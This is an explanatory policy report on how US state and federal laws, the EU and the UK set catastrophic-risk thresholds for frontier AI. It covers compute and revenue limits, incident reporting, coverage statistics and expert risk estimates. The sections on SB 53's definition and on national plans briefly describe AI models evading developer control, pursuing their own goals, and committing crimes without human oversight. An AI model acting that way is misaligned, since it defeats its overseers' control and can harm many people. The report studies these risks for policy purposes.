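# Catastrophic-risk thresholds in national AI policy: which risks are covered, which are excluded, and how the limits are set

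## What a catastrophic-risk threshold is and where governments use one

A catastrophic-risk threshold is a limit, usually a number, that a government uses to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models and companies are subject to special duties because of the very large harms they might cause. Typical harms are mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help, or a damaging cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Some thresholds are based on the harm, and others on the model or the company. The first prominent ones in AI policy date from 2023. Lawmakers have mostly set them high so that the duties apply only to the largest developers.

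California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets one threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model and another at $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations and earns $600 million a year exceeds both.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's full text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, requires such a company to write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it finds and manages catastrophic risks. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's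 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house, every three months or on another schedule it sets.

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. It also may not retaliate against safety staff who report a danger, and it must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Breaking the publication, reporting or framework rules can cost up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

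A rival whose model used 9×10^25 operations, a tenth less than the threshold, is still subject to ordinary law but has none of the duties above. Its revenue makes no difference, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. The company need not report a serious incident involving its model. The statute encourages reports about models below the threshold, but only from developers that have also trained, or begun to train, a model above it. The rival can lose its exemption, because later fine-tuning counts toward the total, and a company comes under the law as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass 10^26 operations.

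The California legislature wrote in its findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that models from these companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

Two other states have since copied most of this. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that both laws use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. The details differ: New York allows 72 hours to report an incident where California allows 15 days, and it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. Illinois's law goes further and is the first in the country to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*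 (2026). Our $600 million developer will need this audit from 2028, but its rival at 9×10^25 operations will not.

### The terms behind the numbers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. A total of 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of chip speed. People who work on AI policy often confuse the two. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine governance frameworks, describes the unit used in statutes as a speed.

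SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

A system trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside that definition, however much compute its training used, because neither its data nor its outputs are general. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its threshold for general models.

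In everyday use "frontier" means whatever is most advanced at the moment. The legal term stays at its number until somebody changes the law.

The European Union instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes exceeding the EU figure as sufficient but not necessary for coverage. By contrast, Executive Order 14110's reporting rule for general-purpose models used only the compute figure, as do the state definitions of a frontier model.

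### Plans, orders, promises and statutes

How much a threshold matters depends on the kind of document that contains it. An action plan states what a government intends to do and usually binds nobody outside it. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, recommends that federal agencies evaluate national security risks in frontier models and build up the field of AI testing. It also recommends restricting federal AI funding for states with onerous AI rules. The plan imposes no requirements on developers. CSIS calls it the guiding strategy for US AI policy and says few concrete details have emerged about how the administration will carry out its safety provisions.

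An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can also affect companies, as when Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting requirements on developers of the largest models. But a later president, acting alone, can revoke it. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

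President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyberattack abilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before they release the model to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as creating mandatory licensing.

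Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises dating from May 2024. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

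A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a bill is a proposal for one. Courts enforce a statute until the legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or a higher law overrides it. Over the past year, the main federal attempts to override state AI rules have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. This has protected the state laws so far, and SB 53 remains in force.

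Voluntary commitments can also become law. The large developers were already publishing safety frameworks before 2025, and the California legislature cited this practice when it made the frameworks compulsory in SB 53. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the law does not prescribe the standards or methods a framework must contain. It does, however, require each company to follow the framework it writes.

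### Five kinds of threshold

The examples in the table come from SB 53, the June 2026 executive order and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026.

| Threshold | Question it answers | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | How bad must an event be to count as a catastrophe? | Deaths, injuries, dollars | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident (SB 53) |
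| Risk | How likely may such a harm be before the risk is unacceptable? | Probability, in figures or in words | A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act) |
| Compute | Did training use enough computing power to call for oversight? | FLOP | More than 10^26 operations (SB 53) |
| Capability | What can the model do? | Test results | A score on a classified cyberattack benchmark (June 2026 order) |
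| Developer size | Is the company large enough to carry heavier duties? | Dollars of revenue or spending | More than $500 million in annual revenue (SB 53) |

A single law can combine several of these, and SB 53 has some version of all five. Compute and revenue determine which companies the law covers, and the harm figures determine what those companies have to look for. The statute requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no numerical probability. Each large developer has to define its own capability thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

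Coverage therefore depends on the two quantities that are easiest to count, neither of which measures danger directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies are prone to drift from their original purpose. It also gives a case for using compute despite this weakness. Training compute is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins and so know in advance whether the law will apply.

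### Scrutiny and release

In California, training a model with more than 10^26 operations subjects the developer to scrutiny under SB 53, but the law requires no official approval before release and gives no agency the power to withdraw a model afterward. The closest it comes to restricting release is holding developers to their own commitments. A developer that promised in its framework to withhold a model with certain abilities could be penalized for releasing it anyway.

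A model can therefore exceed the compute threshold and still be safe. If the 2×10^26 model turned out to be poor at chemistry and hacking, and every assessment found nothing alarming, its developer would still have to publish the framework and the transparency report, because the threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look. It can also miss models that deserve one. Singer and Phillips-Robins observed in October 2025 that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

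Deciding when to stop a model needs a different test from deciding which models to oversee, and the FRONTIER Act includes both. As introduced, the bill uses 10^26 operations to decide which models come under oversight. To suspend or restrict one of them, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses separate tests. It would cover systems above certain training-cost and revenue levels, but the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown only after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

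Some rules fall in between, making release depend on something the developer does but not on a finding that the model is safe. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy a system above 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part in a federal evaluation program, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. New York will not let a large developer operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, which covers ownership details and contact names.

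### Timeline to December 2026

Of the eight measures below, three are in force, and two have been signed and begin to apply in January 2027. The other three are a revoked order, a vetoed bill and a pending bill.

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act. In force; its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.
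- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, a broader forerunner of SB 53. It never became law.
- **December 2024:** South Korea's National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act. In force since January 2026.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53. In force since January 1, 2026.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
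- **July 7, 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315. Its first duties apply from January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028.
- **July 23, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act in the US House. Neither chamber has passed it.

The FRONTIER Act is the entry most likely to change. Its original text would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had yet to appear. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

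The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers by then. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still predicts that progress will be difficult, in part because Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

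The 10^26 figure has outlasted Executive Order 14110, which introduced it as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed technical conditions. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to that order, and the same number now appears in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act.

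## Which risks national AI plans cover and which they leave out

Governments cover some risks much more strongly than others. The weakest form of coverage is a mention, such as when a plan says that AI may displace workers without proposing any action. A measure is stronger because the government commits money, staff or an agency to the problem, for example by testing models or paying for retraining. A duty is stronger still because it requires someone to act, and a regulator, court or funding agency can penalize them if they do not.

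America's AI Action Plan names biological weapons as a risk, recommends testing AI models for it, and proposes a duty to guard against it. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also proposes requiring every institution with federal research funding to get its synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of accepting a laboratory's word.

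That duty would fall on biology laboratories, not on AI companies. The clearest condition the plan would place on frontier developers is about politics: the federal government should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

### The American, British and European plans

The AI plans that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union published in 2025 are mainly plans for growth. The American plan's stated aim is "winning the AI race", according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford wrote for the UK government, makes 50 recommendations, mostly on computing, data, skills and wider use of AI. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) focuses on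 computing infrastructure and raising €200 billion of investment.

Catastrophic risk gets little space in any of the national AI plans. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists seven items under international policy, and the last two, after exports and chip controls, are testing frontier models for security risks and investing in biosecurity.

The table shows what each plan offers on eight risks. "General measure" means the plan supports work on frontier models as a whole without singling out that risk.

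| Risk | United States (July 2025) | United Kingdom (January 2025) | European Union (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Measure: model testing. Proposed duty: DNA screening for federally funded labs | General measure: testing and research at the AI Safety Institute | Defers to the AI Act |
| Cyberattack | Measure: model testing, a center for sharing AI threat information | General measure: testing and research at the AI Safety Institute | Defers to the AI Act |
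| Loss of control | Measure: research on interpretability, control and robustness | General measure: testing and research at the AI Safety Institute | Defers to the AI Act |
| Manipulation | Measure: deepfake standards for courts, checks for foreign influence. Would delete "misinformation" from federal risk guidance | General measure: research on societal resilience | Defers to the AI Act |
| Concentration of power | No measure against it as a risk, but wider access to computing for startups and academics | No measure in the chapter on regulation and safety, but a warning about vendor lock-in in public computing | Measure on a related problem: dependence on foreign technology |
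| Job loss | Measure: a labor-market research hub, rapid retraining | Measure: reskilling | Measure: reskilling, AI apprenticeships |
| Discrimination | No measure. Would delete "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from federal risk guidance | Mention: the interests of marginalized groups | Mention: fundamental rights. Defers to the AI Act |
| Environment | Would delete "climate change" from federal risk guidance and ease environmental permits | Measure: reducing the sustainability risks of data centers | Measure: energy and water efficiency of large computing sites |

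The European column has few entries because the Commission's plan leaves risk duties to the AI Act, and a plan need not address risks that a law already covers. The plan mostly adds help with compliance: a service desk to answer companies' questions, more guidance, and a consultation on where uncertainty about the rules is holding back AI development. Torchio's *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, written for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, called the Commission's commitment to enforcement uncertain.

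The American plan is the most specific about weapons and cyberattack. Its reasoning about loss of control is largely military. According to the plan, engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, so they cannot easily predict what it will do, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. The plan recommends a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to address this. Such research would also be useful against a system that pursued its own goals, but the plan never discusses that possibility.

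The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* covers most of the catastrophic risks in one recommendation. The recommendation is that the government keep expanding the AI Safety Institute's research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience, and quickly make clear how it will regulate frontier models. How much this covers depends on what the institute chooses to study. The institute has since become the UK AI Security Institute, and at the end of 2025 it described its new remit as clearer and more focused. According to a progress report on the plan, 38 of the 50 actions had been met after a year.

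The three governments agree most closely on the risk of job loss, and each addresses it with similar measures. The US plan would have the Department of Labor fund rapid retraining for displaced workers and set up a hub to study AI's effects on employment. The Commission cites a survey finding that 61% of adult workers will need new skills because of AI, while only 15% have had any training in AI tools. The governments' measures help workers adjust after a job changes or disappears, but place no requirements on the companies that build or install the systems.

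National plans disagree most about discrimination and the environment. The US plan directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, climate change and misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organizations use to find and manage AI risks. Some passages about unfair outcomes may remain in the framework, but the plan makes no recommendations about discriminatory decisions by AI systems.

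The US list has since shrunk. Cyberattack is the only risk in the table that the June 2026 executive order singles out for its classified test.

### What 684 federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how 684 U.S. federal documents, including bills, orders and agency guidance, treat 24 kinds of AI risk. They took the documents from AGORA, which CSET maintains, and kept those whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

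Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3 means it describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph. The scale separates mentions from measures fairly well, but it gives a detailed voluntary program the same 3 as a detailed legal requirement.

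Some of the resulting counts, with the number of documents that scored a 3:

- **Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them:** 332 documents (49%), 73 in depth
- **Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems:** 251 (37%), 41 in depth
- **Dangerous capabilities:** 123 (18%), 40 in depth
- **Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm:** 112 (16%), 48 in depth
- **AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones:** 38 (6%), 10 in depth
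- **Environmental harm:** 38 (6%), 2 in depth
- **Inequality and declining job quality:** 36 (5%), 7 in depth
- **Power centralization:** 21 (3%), 1 in depth
- **Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other:** 9 (1%), 1 in depth

The large figure at the top mostly reflects discussion of protecting AI systems from hackers, which a document can cover at length without addressing the harm a system itself might cause. The risks closest to the catastrophic risks in the frontier statutes are dangerous capabilities and weapons, and each appears in fewer than one document in five. About 43% of the documents that mention weapons discuss them in depth, which is the third-highest share for any risk, though no risk reaches 50%.

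Coverage also varies widely among catastrophic risks. Documents mention people using AI for attacks or weapons about three times as often as they mention AI pursuing its own goals, and they discuss such misuse in depth almost five times as often. Federal policy mainly covers misuse by people, but it also addresses everyday harms. Unfair discrimination (87 documents) and privacy (184) both get more attention than a system that escapes its operators' control.

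These counts have several limits. They include proposals as well as enacted law and are not weighted by importance, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute in force. One of the 684 documents is a section of a flood-forecasting act about a research fellowship in hydrology, and it counts the same as a major executive order. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it, such as most consumer-protection and banking law. The counts also omit state laws, including SB 53, and anything after the January cutoff, including the June 2026 order and the FRONTIER Act.

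Before using Claude to score the whole archive, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET. A full validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative published its governance map, based on a March 2026 snapshot. The same group had found that Claude tends to overstate coverage when documents contain governance-related language. That error would inflate the counts, so it cannot explain the low figures for power centralization and multi-agent risks, and the true figures may be lower.

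Hung and colleagues used a subset of federal documents from a larger project, which had classified more than 1,000 documents by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The least-covered risks in the larger set are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, power centralization and environmental harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This is weak confirmation at best, because both analyses use the same archive and scoring model, and most of the documents are American.

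*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 prominent instruments, including laws, declarations and company frameworks, on how they address 29 risks. Scores range from 0, for an instrument that doesn't mention the risk, to 3, for one that has provisions with enforcement. The average is 0.64. Only 2% of the scores are 3s, and nearly all of those are for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The scores are one author's judgments, and another reader might score many of them differently, but the errors would have to be very large for enforcement to be widespread.

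The essay also finds that Anthropic's safety framework averages 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. On economic and systemic risks, however, Anthropic's framework scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scores zero. Company frameworks cover what a model might do in detail but barely cover the possible effects of the company's own success. By making such frameworks compulsory, SB 53 gave legal force to a type of document that had never had much to do with jobs or market power.

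### Which risks experts consider most severe

Low coverage is only a problem if the risk is serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. After each round, the experts saw the spread of the others' answers and their anonymous reasoning, and could revise their own answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

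For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or rights. SB 53's threshold is much lower, at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific safeguards, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

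Without new safeguards, five risks had the highest average severity on a scale of 1 to 5:

- **Dangerous capabilities:** severity 3.49, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe
- **Weapons and cyberattacks:** 3.49, with a 21.0% chance
- **Competitive dynamics:** 3.49, with a 16.6% chance
- **Power centralization:** 3.47, with an 18.0% chance
- **False or misleading information:** 3.44, with a 12.8% chance

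The order means very little, since the top and bottom are only 0.05 points apart. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

These percentages are averages of subjective judgments, and nobody has checked them against events. They also cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. The experts never estimated one, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring one because the same event could involve several risks. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent, for example, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

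The numbers may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own specialty, and experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a true figure of about 2% would also be within that range of the panel's 21%. The rubric adds more noise because it groups "authoritarian lock-in" with a million deaths.

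The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that worried them most, which removes the problem of specialists rating their own field. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts), followed by power centralization (24%).

### Where expert concern and coverage diverge

Federal documents and the experts are not far apart on several of the gravest risks. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and false information each appear in 13% to 18% of the documents, and competitive dynamics appear in 37%. The last figure may be unreliable. The scoring rules count a document only if it treats the race as a source of danger, but a language model scoring hundreds of texts about beating China could easily include some that only call for winning the race.

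Power centralization is the clear outlier in how little attention it gets relative to its estimated risk. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about three quarters of each estimate's uncertainty range overlaps with the other's. Yet only one federal document covers power centralization in depth, compared with 48 for weapons and cyberattacks.

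Environmental harm and unemployment show a similar mismatch. Both are among the five risks that the panel still put above 10% with pragmatic safeguards in place. Two documents cover environmental harm in depth, and seven cover inequality and job quality. One expert on the panel said power centralization persists because the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes cannot easily change. Better model testing, the measure all these governments favor most, would not address this problem.

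Only 38 documents mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. This is another gap, and a less expected one given how often the risk comes up in public debate. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17% without new safeguards, close to their figure for competitive dynamics.

A difference of 48 to one between two risks that experts rate almost equally needs an explanation, but these findings don't prove that the government should write more documents about power. Coverage and severity are different quantities, as Hung and colleagues stress, and a single well-enforced law can do more than a hundred bills. The two studies also share several researchers and a list of risks, so a flaw in how the list divides up the subject would affect both.

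### The reasons governments give

Plans seldom state why they omit a risk, so readers must infer the reasons from how governments describe their general approach. The most common reason is that other law already applies. The European Commission points to the AI Act, Britain relies on its existing sector regulators, and the US plan suggests that regulators use model evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

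National AI plans often have good reason to leave out risks that other laws already cover. The Delphi panel rated the financial sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the federal documents on any broad area of risk mention it. Banks and insurers already work under heavy general regulation, which AGORA mostly leaves out, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean neglect. Hung and colleagues still suspect gaps where AI brings something new, such as manipulation by algorithms or decisions nobody can explain. Existing law also covers fraud and discrimination, which were illegal long before language models existed.

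Relying on existing laws works much less well for the environment in the United States. The laws that would fill the gap are the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, but the plan that drops climate change from NIST's guidance also recommends loosening rules under all three to speed up data centers. Britain has a milder version of the problem because its approach needs regulators who are ready for AI. A year after the British plan appeared, only half of its recommendations on regulation had been met, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026), and the government was still working with regulators on sandboxes, the supervised trials in which companies test new products.

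There may be no adequate older law for power centralization. Competition law deals with mergers and abuse of market dominance, but Saeri and colleagues describe a broader worry: economies and states have always needed people's labor and consent, and if AI replaces enough of that labor, strikes, boycotts and votes lose some of their force. It is hard to see which existing regulator would be responsible for that.

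Plans may also leave out some risks because the evidence is thin. The British plan comes close to giving this reason when it says it is unclear how and when AI will change the labor market. Studying a problem before regulating it is sensible, and the American research hub on jobs is a reasonable response to real uncertainty. But the plans do not seem to apply the same standard to other risks. The US plan says only that frontier models "may pose" new security risks in the near future, and on that basis recommends testing, recruitment and a mandatory screening rule. Data centers' use of power and water is also far easier to measure than a model's contribution to a hypothetical bioweapon.

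The choice of which risks to cover is better explained by the tools governments have than by the strength of the evidence, which would put environmental harm well above weapons. An agency can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack and get a score that it or others can act on. No comparable test exists for whether a company has become too powerful, and people disagree about what the right answer would be. The forum essay makes a similar argument, that governance depends more on what institutions can already do than on the size of the risk.

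Free speech is a specifically American reason for leaving out a risk. The US plan removes misinformation from NIST's guidance under a heading about protecting free speech and American values. The argument has some merit, because officials who decide what counts as misinformation can use that power against their critics. The plan still recommends forensic standards for deepfakes in court and checks on foreign AI systems for malign influence, and Trump had already signed a law against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. The free-speech argument does not obviously extend to climate change, which the plan removes from the guidance in the same sentence as misinformation.

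All three plans emphasize competitiveness. The American one calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Clifford judged the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing to be much greater than the risks of doing too much, and the Commission wants simpler rules so that European companies can compete. Competitiveness is a coherent reason to avoid imposing duties, since complying takes money and time and is hardest on small companies, but it does not explain why a plan would leave a risk out altogether. A government study of market concentration would cost developers almost nothing, and governments themselves already pay for retraining.

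Competitiveness does explain how the plans treat the race itself. The Delphi panel put competitive dynamics among its five most severe risks, reasoning that companies and states in a hurry release unsafe systems. The US plan is about winning that race, the EU insists that it is "far from over", and the UK wants national champions at the frontier. A government with that aim will find it awkward to list the race among the dangers. This may be a serious omission, because the panel thought that pragmatic safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. It is unclear from the study whether the reduction is large because the problem is easy to reduce or because the risk started high.

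## What counts as a catastrophe in law

American frontier laws attach their duties to a single definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do one of three things. These are the enumerated pathways:

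- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet every part of SB 53's definition, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm figures and the three pathways as if meeting any one were enough. A model that escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody has not caused a catastrophe under the law. Neither has a model that helps someone build a truck bomb and kill 200 people, because SB 53 does not list explosives, although America's AI Action Plan names them as a danger.

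### The definition clause by clause

The definition covers risks, so it applies before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does. A developer has to consider what its model could do. The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes very remote ones. Because there is no numerical limit, developers have to judge for themselves how unlikely a risk must be to be excluded.

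The next clause covers a developer's storage and internal use of a model as well as its release. Thieves could steal a model from the company's servers, or the model could do damage while employees are still testing it. The developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the main cause.

New York at first chose a stricter test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. This test would apply to nearly every weapons attack, and it would be hard to show that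 a massacre was a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. The amended law drops the test, as Gluck notes.

SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 30 people dead and 21 seriously injured would meet it. The law does not define "serious injury". Property can be tangible or intangible, which probably includes cryptocurrency. It is less clear whether lost income counts. For example, a cyberattack that closed a large port for two weeks could cost businesses billions of dollars in delayed trade while damaging very little property.

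"Single incident" has no definition either. If two groups use the same model to make the same nerve agent and each kills 30 people, the natural reading is that these are two incidents, each too small to meet the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, gives the wording of an earlier draft as "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have made it much easier to count the two attacks together.

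The pathways predate the figures. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists three similar dangers that Executive Order 14110 named in 2023: making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control through deception.

California chose these pathways because of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that each pathway involves something that once required an expert. A search engine might lead someone to research on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that research and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

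The second pathway covers only what a model does more or less on its own. If a criminal directs the model through an attack and checks its work, there is meaningful human oversight, so the attack is excluded no matter how much of the labor the model did. The pathway's short list of crimes also omits arson and sabotage, so if an autonomous model destroyed $2 billion of machinery without hacking anything or hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify. The third pathway has no list of crimes, so once a model has evaded control, killing 51 people by any means qualifies.

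The incident must also involve a frontier model, except in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Those protections apply the same definition to any foundation model, so safety staff at a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

### How the figures changed

The table compares the main versions in order. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk".

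| Measure | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Single incident? | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention |
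| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Incident, scheme or course of conduct | Expert-level weapons help; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; evading control |
| SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Expert-level weapons help; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading control |
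| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53 |
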